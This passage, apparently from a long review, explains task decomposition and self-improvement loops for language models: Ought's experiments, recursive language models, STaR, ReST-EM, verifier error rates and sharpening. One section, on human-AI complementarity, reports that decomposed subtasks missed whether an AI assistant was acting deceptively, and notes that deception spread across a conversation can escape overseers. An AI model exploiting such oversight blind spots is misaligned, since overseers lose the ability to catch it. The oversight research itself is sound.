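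In 2019 Ought switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of finished work, which is also what recursive reward modelling does. By October, more than 60 participants were spending a total of over 150 hours a week on its experiments. In one experiment, Ought wrote short structured arguments for claims about film reviews, some valid and some not. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step held.

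*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*, from January 2020, reports that this exposed some of the invalid arguments, because arguments for false claims contained implausible steps. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. If people judged each step correctly 90% of the time, independently, they would get every step right in only 59% of five-step arguments. Ought expected more varied evidence, larger trees and different guidelines to help.

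### Early results with language models

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu et al., 2021) is an early example of people supervising a task in pieces. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, far too long for the model to process at once. People demonstrated and compared summaries of the individual pieces, so they could train the model without reading whole books.

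Wu and colleagues tested the method on 40 popular books published in 2020, and people who had read each book rated its summary from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries received a 6, about the average for a human-written summary, around 5% of the time, and a 5 around 15% of the time. The method could therefore summarise whole books, but usually much less well than a person. Many of the summaries read like a list of events. Splitting a book by position in the text makes this likely, because the model summarises chapter 2 without information about which details the ending will depend on.

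Arithmetic was an easier case. GPT-3 was poor at multi-step sums, but EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* reports a major improvement from breaking them into simpler operations, similar to the benefit a person gets from pen and paper. As in the 2018 tasks, the experimenters already knew the right way to split the problem.

Splitting a task can also be worthwhile when it makes answers easier to check, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the text may have little to do with how it reached the answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic used four question-answering datasets to compare ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a method in which the model wrote subquestions and answered each in a separate context, without seeing the main question.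 To measure faithfulness, they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and recorded how often the final answer changed. If it rarely changes, the written reasoning can't be determining it.

Using separate contexts made the reasoning considerably more faithful but lost some of the accuracy that step-by-step reasoning provides. This may be worthwhile for an overseer, because someone who finds a wrong subanswer in such a system has probably found why the final answer is wrong.

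### Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, December 2025) provides much stronger evidence for splitting. Its method is for inputs too long for a model to handle well. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, which was 272,000 tokens for GPT-5. Accuracy often drops long before the input reaches that limit.

A recursive language model never loads the whole input into its context window. It works as follows:

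1. A program stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only a short description of it, such as its length and first few words.
2. The model writes code to look at parts of the input. This code can also call a language model on any piece of text, including inside a loop that makes thousands of calls.
3. The session runs the code, keeps the results in variables and returns a shortened version of any printed output. The model then writes more code.
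4. When the model sets a variable called "Final", the program returns its contents as the answer.

Suppose the input is a list of thousands of questions, and the task is to count how many are about a place. The model can write a loop that has a sub-call label each question, and Python then counts the labels exactly. The maximum depth limits how far the calls can nest. At depth 1 the sub-calls are ordinary model calls, and at depth 2 they can open their own Python sessions and make further calls.

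Zhang and colleagues tested this on questions about computer code (CodeQA), questions that need facts from several of 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus), and a labelling and counting task like the one above (OOLONG). In a harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. GPT-5 ran the session and the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for OOLONG-Pairs, which uses F1, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong entries in a list.

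| GPT-5 setup | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary call | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Python session, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Sub-calls, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Sub-calls, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Sub-calls, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The second row matters most for judging whether splitting helps. On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, most of the gain came from letting one model search the input with code, and sub-calls added only a few points. The ordinary call scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the input of 6 to 11 million tokens doesn't fit in the context window. With the input in a file, the coding agent OpenCode scored 64.0 on CodeQA and 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly better than the depth-1 system on both.

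On OOLONG, the session without sub-calls did worse than a single ordinary call. Code alone can search for keywords, but it can't identify what a question is about. Adding sub-calls raised the score by 20 points. On OOLONG-Pairs, OpenCode scored 4.8, while the recursive system reached 76.0 at depth 3. So coordinated calls beat one call when nearly every line of a long input needs a small judgement and a program can combine the results.

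On OOLONG, the depth-1 system cost an average of $0.43 per question, about three times the $0.14 for an ordinary call, so it would be fairer to compare it with a vote over three ordinary calls. On OOLONG-Pairs, an ordinary call scores 0.1, and no realistic number of repeats would make it competitive. Depth 1 was also cheaper there than the session without sub-calls, at $0.33 against $0.69.

A separate test that bears on Wentworth's argument used LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of interdependent subproblems. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% in an ordinary call and 50.6% as a recursive model. Its score rose from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess, but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to split the problems, mathematics rose to 32.0%, computer science to 46.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. So the problems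 could be split usefully, but in two of the five subjects the model was bad at finding the split.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way. They used 1,000 selected runs in which a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, wrote the code and Qwen3-8B answered the sub-calls. After training, the small model improved by a median of 28.3% across the four tasks above, although the training tasks were unrelated to them. This is evidence that a model can learn to split tasks from a modest number of examples. But it isn't a round of iterated amplification, because the teacher was a larger model and the student learned to run the recursive procedure rather than to answer without it.

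### When more splitting makes things worse

The gains depend on which model does the splitting. With Qwen3-Coder-480B, OOLONG scores rose from 36.0 for an ordinary call to 48.0 at depth 1, then fell to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to mistakes in the model's code. A model that often writes faulty code in the main session also does so in the sub-sessions, and the failed outputs go back to the session that called them.

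*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, March 2026) reproduced part of the work with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Both scored 100% in ordinary calls on a simple task, finding one phrase in a long text. When DeepSeek was run as a recursive model, its score dropped to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, and the average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 and then 344.5. In one depth-2 run, the question asked for "magic numbers" hidden in the text, but DeepSeek instead gave the magic numbers from nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126).

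On OOLONG, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% in an ordinary call to 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. DeepSeek rose from 0% to 42.1% at depth 1, then fell to 33.7% at depth 2. Much of that rise may come from formatting, because according to Wang's notes, DeepSeek found the answers in the 0% run but wrote them in the wrong format. Each condition was a single run of 20 questions, so the difference between DeepSeek's two depths amounts to less than two questions. The drops for Kimi K2 at depth 1 and for DeepSeek on the simple task are more convincing. In both cases, the model was already doing well without splitting.

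Splitting the task hurt most on legal and policy questions. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) gave models a set of rules and the facts of a case. The tasks included calculating US federal tax, judging whether a statement about someone's tax position follows from the law, and working out airline baggage fees. The paper compared a single prompt containing all the rules with a recursive setup in which a supervising model could send up to 50 calls to workers running the same model.

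| GPT-5.1 setup | Airline fees | Tax calculation | Tax, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the rules in one prompt | 0.863 | 0.543 | 0.700 |
| One agent searching a file of rules | 0.889 | 0.692 | 0.748 |
| Recursive setup | 0.125 | 0.114 | 0.683 |

In the middle row, a single agent read the rules from a file instead of the prompt, kept everything it found in one context, and did no worse. Scores fell when the system divided the work between a supervisor and workers, probably because the rules refer to each other. A worker that receives one section of a tax law can apply it correctly and still be wrong, because an exception or a definition is elsewhere. An error in one intermediate amount then makes the final figure wrong. A yes-or-no answer can still be right despite such an error, and guessing also does far better on those questions, which may be why that score barely moved.

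These results don't establish that splitting always fails on legal questions. Dou and colleagues turned off GPT-5.1's extended reasoning and tested one implementation, limited to ten rounds of code. The rules also fitted into a single prompt, so the recursive setup could add little.

### When the subtasks lose the question

The splits described so far at least addressed the right question, but Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that a split can miss it altogether. They wanted to know whether people and AI could do better together than either could alone. In one condition, GPT-5-mini broke each question into an average of nearly nine subtasks and answered each with a confidence score. People answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, and GPT-5-mini combined the results into a final answer.

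Xu and colleagues tried this on the questions where the model's confidence was lowest. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on fact-finding questions, 25 on questions about long texts, and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. It fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The eight datasets had only 122 test questions in total, so some of these changes reflect a difference of two or three answers.

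The method did not help on the three datasets about detecting deception. The main analysis gives a score of 0% on each, while the introduction describes this as a gain of zero points, so the exact figure is less clear than the cause. People were supposed to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. If the conversation was about gardening, GPT-5-mini wrote subtasks about the gardening advice. None of the subtasks covered whether the assistant was being deceptive, so every subanswer could be correct without helping people make that judgment.

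This matters for iterated amplification because an overseer would rely on the same kind of question to catch a misbehaving model. In iterated amplification, however, a person, or a model trained to imitate that person, splits the task, and a person might have kept track of the real question. But copies further down the tree see only the subquestions they receive. Deception can also be spread across a conversation so that no single part looks wrong.

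In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues cite this failure and try to fix it. In their version, the model first states the overall objective and explains how each subtask relates to it. They tested it on 3,957 questions in areas such as deception, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents, with three or more human ratings per question.

Overall human accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with it. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that Google's Gemini model had answered correctly, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it had answered wrongly. People were agreeing with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The interface probably encouraged this by showing the model's answers to subtasks on which the model was confident. In one dataset about cultural knowledge, the model had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so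 people had little to do except review its work. The results come from separate studies without confirmed random assignment, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Even so, keeping the purpose in view does not seem to be enough if people stop judging independently.

### What to ask before splitting a task

The first question is whether the parts are independent enough for each subquestion to include everything needed to answer it. The labels in OOLONG hardly depend on each other. In permutation powering, the second subquestion depends on the answer to the first, but that answer is a single number, which $H$ can include. In a tax calculation, a worker may need definitions and exceptions from all over the law, and someone has to know which ones to pass on. If a subquestion can't include everything needed, one model with access to the whole text will probably do better.

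The parts also have to be easy enough to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends considering how easily any task can be checked before delegating it. A program can check a formal proof or code, so it matters less who produced it. For a subjective task such as designing a logo, a person has to specify what counts as good and give feedback along the way. Many subquestions fall between the two. For example, Ought's participants often disagreed about a single step of an argument about a film review. Splitting a question into parts that nobody can reliably judge creates more places for errors without making errors easier to catch.

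An overseer can check whether a split preserves the purpose of the original question by imagining that every subanswer is correct and asking whether they would answer that question. For the gardening conversation, they wouldn't. This check takes a minute and needs no experiment, but someone who still has the original question in mind has to do it at every level of the tree.

Finally, splitting a task is worthwhile only if it works better than other uses of the same computation. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model working through them in one call gets each step right 95% of the time, so it gets the whole task right in about 60% of calls. Suppose also that splitting raises accuracy to 99% per step, but the system makes a mistake when combining the answers 10% of the time. The split system then succeeds about 81% of the time. If it uses as much computation as three ordinary calls, the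 alternative is to attempt the whole task three times. If errors are independent, at least one of the three attempts succeeds 94% of the time, so repeating the task is better than splitting it when a program can recognise a correct final answer. Without such a program, splitting is better, because at least two of the three attempts agree on the correct answer only about 65% of the time. On these invented numbers, splitting is most valuable when nobody can check the whole answer, which is the situation Christiano designed iterated amplification for.

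## Selecting the best of a model's own outputs

Attempting a whole task several times can work better than splitting it into parts, as long as something can recognise a correct answer. The training loop is also much simpler. A developer samples many answers from a model, keeps the good ones and fine-tunes the model on them. This requires only a supply of questions and a verifier, which can be any program, rule, person or model that judges whether an answer is correct or good.

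If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, at least one of eight samples will be correct 94% of the time. A perfect verifier could therefore find a correct training example for nearly every such problem. Real verifiers make mistakes, and those mistakes largely determine how much the model can improve over repeated rounds of training.

### STaR: keeping the reasoning that reached the right answer

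Language models answer many questions better when they write out their reasoning first, but few datasets contain reasoning for them to imitate. Questions with only a final answer are much more common. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used such questions to produce the missing reasoning. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and about ten worked examples. Their loop has four steps:

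1. The model reads the worked examples and a question, then writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the known one and keeps the reasoning if they match.
3. If they don't match, the program shows the model the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. The program stores this reasoning without the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided.
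4. The developers fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything they kept, then return to step 1 with the new model.

Step 3 provides hints because the loop would otherwise stop once the model solved no new questions. Going back to the original GPT-J in step 4 reduces overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples instead of learning something that applies to new ones.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with the worked examples alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, without reasoning, raised this to 60.0%. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the gain was much smaller in percentage points, from 3.1% to 10.7%. The model could produce usable reasoning for less than 29% of the GSM8K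 training questions, and hints added almost no others.

A model can reach the correct answer through poor reasoning. With five options, a guess is right 20% of the time, and Zelikman and colleagues found that some of the examples they kept only asserted that the chosen option fitted the question. They also tried sampling more randomly to collect more correct answers. In arithmetic, the model's written steps then drifted into nonsense and the model stopped improving, even though every answer in its training data was correct.

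### ReST-EM: many samples per problem

In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a simpler loop, called ReST-EM, with the much larger PaLM 2 models. In the "generate" step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition maths problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding problems from the APPS dataset. An automatic check kept the solutions that gave the known answer or passed the tests. In the "improve" step, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the solutions that remained. They gave the model no hints, because hints in early trials had led to many solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

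The researchers kept at most ten solutions per problem. Without this limit, a problem the model solves 90% of the time would supply about 29 examples and one it solves 10% of the time would supply three, so training would mostly repeat what the model could already do.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating a target and fitting a model to it. Here the target is

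$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving solution $y$ to problem $x$, and $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. So the target is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the rest scaled up. If 30% of a model's solutions are correct, each correct one becomes 3.3 times as likely. A model that imitated the target perfectly would solve every training problem on which it had ever succeeded, and the interesting measurement is what happens on problems outside the training set.

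On MATH, test accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points for the small PaLM 2 and 6.3 for the large one. The gains on APPS were similar. Solutions written by the model also made better training data than solutions written by people, even when Singh and colleagues used the same 5,000 questions and one solution per question. The researchers suggest that the model's own solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what it would write anyway.

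Repeating the loop helped less. The large model scored 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while a single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%. On APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy even as accuracy on the training problems kept rising. APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH, and the researchers attributed the drop to overfitting.

### The same loop in newer reasoning models

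Most developers of reasoning models now use a continuous version called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a few problems, a program scores the attempts, and the model is updated slightly before its next attempts. ReST-EM, by contrast, collects a batch of solutions from a fixed model before training on any of them. DeepSeek used RLVR for DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight reasoning model it released in January 2025.

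The two versions are close relatives. Zelikman and colleagues showed that STaR approximates the standard reinforcement-learning update,

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

where $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the model's reasoning and answer for question $x_i$. The last factor is the change in parameters that would make this attempt more likely. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so wrong attempts have no effect. Many current algorithms first subtract the average score of all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and training also makes the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every attempt counts zero and the model learns nothing from the problem,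 which is the same limit that led to STaR's hints.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes extending the loop from single lines of reasoning to strategies for finding them. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully automatic cycle in which the model collects its own data, selects from it, trains on it and refines its answers when in use. Selection is the hardest of these stages to leave to the model.

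### Who or what does the selecting

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the available signals from strongest (formal verifiers) to weakest (a model's unaided assessment of its own work). They observe that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with stronger signals. This pattern comes from very different projects rather than a controlled comparison, but the experiments below are consistent with it.

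The strictest selector is a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement isn't quite the theorem people wanted. Program tests run the code, but only on the inputs they include, so a sorting function can pass a dozen tests and still crash on an empty list. Comparing a final answer with a known one is easy, but as STaR showed, this doesn't check the reasoning. All three methods depend on people to write the formal statements, tests or answers, or to build the systems that generate them.

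Majority voting needs no answer key, because a program samples many answers to a question and keeps the most common one. Given enough samples, the vote will almost always be right if the model is right 30% of the time and no single mistake comes up more than 10% of the time. But if one mistake comes up 40% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong, and more samples make this more certain. In practice, voting often helps. Singh and colleagues found that a vote over 64 samples from the large PaLM 2 scored 44.0% on MATH before ReST-EM and 48.8% after it. The trained model's single answers scored about 42%, so voting still improved accuracy after training.

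Responses to instructions such as "write a polite reply to this complaint" have no final answers to count, but the model itself can judge them. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces a typical judging prompt, which uses a five-point scale. A response gets one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the request, a third for answering its basic elements usefully, and so on.

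In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several responses to each instruction and score them, then trained it on pairs of these responses to favour the higher-scoring one. After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. It had also become a better judge, which matters because a judge that never improved would eventually limit the model's progress. However, AlpacaEval 2.0 also uses a language model as its judge, so part of the gain may come from features that such judges tend to favour, like length.

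Self-rewarding methods have done less well on tasks where answers are right or wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods perform poorly on mathematics. Its method has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Selecting outputs by vote or with a judge can also cause a model to collapse during longer training, as a later section describes.

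### Why hard problems need a stricter verifier

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model has a 30% success rate, then in 100 attempts the verifier accepts on average 27 of the 30 right answers and 7 of the 70 wrong ones, so 79% of the accepted answers are right. At a 5% success rate, it accepts on average 4.5 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted answers are right.

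| Model's success rate | Eight samples contain a right answer | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 90% |
| 30% | 94% | 79% |
| 5% | 34% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% | 8% |

The verifier multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.9/0.1, or 9. That is enough when the ratio starts at 3 to 7, but not when it starts at 1 to 19. For hard problems, the most useful change is to accept fewer wrong answers, even if this means losing many right ones and having to sample more. At a 5% success rate, a verifier that accepts only half of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones gives a training set that is 72% right.

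A developer could easily miss this because the overall accuracy of accepted answers can look high. Suppose the model has an 80% success rate on half the problems in a training set and 5% on the other half. With the original verifier, 87% of all accepted answers are right, but the figure for the harder half is still 32%.

Training data that is 32% right is better than a model that is 5% right, so imitating it should help at first. What happens next depends on the kind of mistakes the verifier makes. If they are random, and the model imitates the accepted answers perfectly, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine, and accuracy goes from 5% to 32%, then 81%, then 97%.

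Now suppose the verifier always accepts one wrong answer, which the model gives 9.5% of the time, and rejects all the others. It still accepts 10% of wrong answers overall, and the first round still raises accuracy to 32%. But the model now gives that one wrong answer the other 68% of the time, and the verifier accepts it every time, so further rounds don't help. Accuracy falls to 30% in the next round and 28% in the one after.

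### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models gain from selecting among their own answers. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$, they define the generation-verification gap as

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

$J(f)$ is the accuracy of the generator $f$. $\hat{u}_g$ is the score that the verifier gives an answer, and $w$ turns this score into a weight, such as 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is the distribution of answers after this weighting. The gap is accuracy after selection minus accuracy before it. When the same model generates and scores the answers, the gap measures how much accuracy the model could gain by using its own scores to select answers.

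A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the worked example, a success rate of 30% gives a gap of 49 points and a relative gap of 71%, while a success rate of 5% gives a gap of 27 points and a relative gap of 29%.

The gap also gives a minimum for the gain from one round of training:

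$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \ge \mathrm{gap}(f_t, g) - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the most accuracy that imperfect imitation can lose. This puts the two halves of the loop into one line, with amplification as the gap and distillation as the error.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had each model check its own answers. They used base models, which have had only their initial training on text, because later versions such as Llama 3.1 may already have gone through a similar loop. The results below are for Qwen-2 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The checking method varied by task.

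| Task | 7B accuracy | 7B gap | 72B accuracy | 72B gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 76.4% | +2.0 | 81.7% | +2.1 |
| Trivia (Natural Questions) | 29.1% | +0.8 | 41.5% | +0.3 |
| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | 2.1% | −0.1 | 8.8% | +17.0 |

The gaps in mathematics are real but far smaller than the 49 points in the worked example. One reason is that the models rated their own maths answers too highly. On a scale of 1 to 10, the most common score was 10. Combining checks helped a little. For the 72B model, three checking methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points each, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

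Models gain almost nothing from selecting among their own answers to trivia questions, because checking who won a particular race takes the same knowledge as answering. Even when a task is easier to check than to do, a given model may be unable to check it. Checking a sudoku grid is much easier than filling it in, but only the largest models benefited. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of checked mathematics during their initial training but very little checked sudoku, so the smaller ones lack the reasoning to check a grid.

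Bigger models generally gained more. With a stable method of checking, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, and the smallest models had no gap at all. When one model checked another, the gap widened with a stronger verifier and narrowed with a stronger generator, because the stronger generator's mistakes were harder to detect. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, where the overseer is the weaker party. In the experiments, using a weaker model to check a stronger one did not always produce a gain.

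Song and colleagues also ran the whole loop repeatedly on grade-school maths. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Over those rounds pass@k rose for small values of k but fell for large ones, so the models answered more reliably but found correct answers to fewer questions overall. The decline at large k did not occur when the researchers used the known answers to select outputs, but it did when a 72B model checked a 7B one, because the stronger verifier still accepted some wrong answers and the small model converged on them. The systematic mistake in the worked example would have the same effect.

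Part of the apparent progress came from formatting rather than reasoning. Two of the models improved in the first round by more than their gap could explain, because they had learned during fine-tuning to put the answer in the format the scoring program required.

### Sharpening: getting out what is already there

A model that trains on its own selections, with no answer key or other outside signal, receives no new information about the world. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain why it can improve anyway. A model can quickly calculate how probable a given response is, but finding its most probable response may require searching an enormous number of them. If the more probable responses also tend to be better, the model contains useful information that takes a lot of computation to extract, and training can let the model use that information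 with little computation.

They call this sharpening. A sharpened model $\hat{\pi}$ gives, at least approximately, the response with the highest self-reward:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x; \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The self-reward can be any score that comes from the base model alone, such as the model's rating of its own response or the total probability of all responses with the same final answer, which a majority vote estimates. Most of the theory uses the simplest choice, the log-probability of the whole response, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$.

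Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, doesn't always find the most likely response. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. Method A has three about equally likely continuations, so each complete solution has a probability of about 20%. Method B leads to one particular solution 90% of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding starts with method A, so it misses the 36% solution. Sampling several complete solutions and keeping the most probable one would usually find it.

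Reinforcement learning with this reward, and a penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the base model, leads to

$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Three responses at 50%, 30% and 20% become about 66%, 24% and 11%, and their order never changes. AlphaGo Zero's search, by contrast, could make an unlikely move the most likely one, because looking ahead added information from the rules of Go. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an iterated version in which the reward is the log-probability under the current model, so each round sharpens the result of the previous round.

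How much sampling this takes depends on what Huang and colleagues call coverage. Writing $y^*(x)$ for the base model's most probable response to question $x$, the coverage coefficient is

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If a model gives its best response to a question with a probability of 5%, it takes 20 samples on average to see that response once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any method needs grows at least in proportion to the average of this figure across questions, and that fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes close to this minimum. A few hard questions can dominate the average. If 99% of questions have a best response with a probability of 50%, and 1% have one with a probability of one in a million, the average is about 10,000, nearly all of it from the 1%. They also show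 that reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid needing this many samples, but only for models with a suitable mathematical structure.

In their experiments, choosing the most probable of up to 50 samples beat taking one random sample for every combination of model and task. The results against greedy decoding were mixed. Sometimes the most probable response was a short one that skipped the reasoning. Fine-tuning on the selected responses improved Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, over greedy decoding, with relative gains of 19% on MATH but only 2% on grade-school maths. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers fine-tuned only on combinations of model and task that had already looked promising and reported the best point in each training run.

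### Does selection create new ability?

The sharpening theory covers models that grade themselves. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that training on known answers has so far mostly not taught models anything new, although the outside information it brings in could make that possible. The paper compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, using pass@k at large k to measure which problems a model can solve at all. The range of solvable problems often narrowed as training went on, and the trained models' reasoning was already among the outputs the base models could produce. Six popular algorithms gave similar results.

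Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 95% of attempts and never solves B, so its average accuracy rises from 16% to 47.5%. But given 200 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

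Narrowing doesn't seem inevitable when the verifier has the right answers. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved pass@k at every k they tested, usually most at k = 1. Song and colleagues found no loss at large k when they selected outputs using known answers. Both studies used a few rounds of fine-tuning, so the narrowing seen in RLVR may come from its longer or more aggressive training.

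Others have replied that the training in such comparisons was too short or badly ordered. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer than usual and reported that it could solve some problems that the base model failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for presenting training problems in a planned order, or curriculum, typically from easy to hard.

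Pass@k can overstate or understate what a model can solve. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts. So a base model's high pass@k may partly reflect lucky guesses, unless somebody also checks the reasoning. 256 failed attempts also don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of failing all 256.

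Showing that the base model could have produced the same reasoning also proves less than it seems to, because a language model gives almost any text a probability above zero. In practice, the size of that probability matters. If training raises a solution's frequency from one in a million attempts to one in two, the solution was in a sense "already there" in the base model, but it was too rare to use.

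At the start of STaR's arithmetic experiment, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds with hints, it got 89.5% right on sums of one to five digits. Without hints, it learned each length only after it could do the one below. When Zelikman and colleagues continued training on longer sums, the model also solved many with nine and ten digits, which were longer than any it had trained on. They did not measure pass@k for the original GPT-J, but if it had a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, it would have solved nearly every two-digit sum within 1,000 tries. Training may therefore have only made correct two-digit answers that the model could already produce more likely. It is harder to explain the results on the longest sums this way.

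The reason is that improvements at each step multiply over a long solution. If training raises a model's accuracy per step from 50% to 95%, its success rate on the ten-step task in the previous section rises from about one in 1,000 to 60%. The model could already do every step, and training has only made it take the correct steps more often, but it now solves, more often than not, problems that it almost never solved before. Each of these problems can also become the starting point for a longer one.

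Selection can't supply knowledge that the model never had, which is why it gained almost nothing in the trivia test. A stronger teacher can supply missing knowledge. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that training on a teacher's answers added new patterns of reasoning, and in the ReST-EM experiments the small PaLM 2 learned more from the large model's solutions than from its own.

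## Training the model to imitate its amplified self

Once a vote, a verifier or a tree of subquestions has produced better answers than the model gives on its own, the developer trains the model to give such answers directly. This distillation step can be ordinary fine-tuning, but the developer has to decide how much of the amplified system's work to copy, whose text to train on, and whether each round starts from the original model or the latest one.

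### Final answers or whole transcripts

An amplified system produces an answer and a transcript of the subquestions, drafts and checks that led to it. A model that trains on whole transcripts learns the procedure, as Qwen3-8B did from recursive runs, and people can still inspect its reasoning. But it has to write all that text every time it answers a question. A model that trains only on the final answers can skip the text, which uses much less compute, as long as it can still get the answers right.

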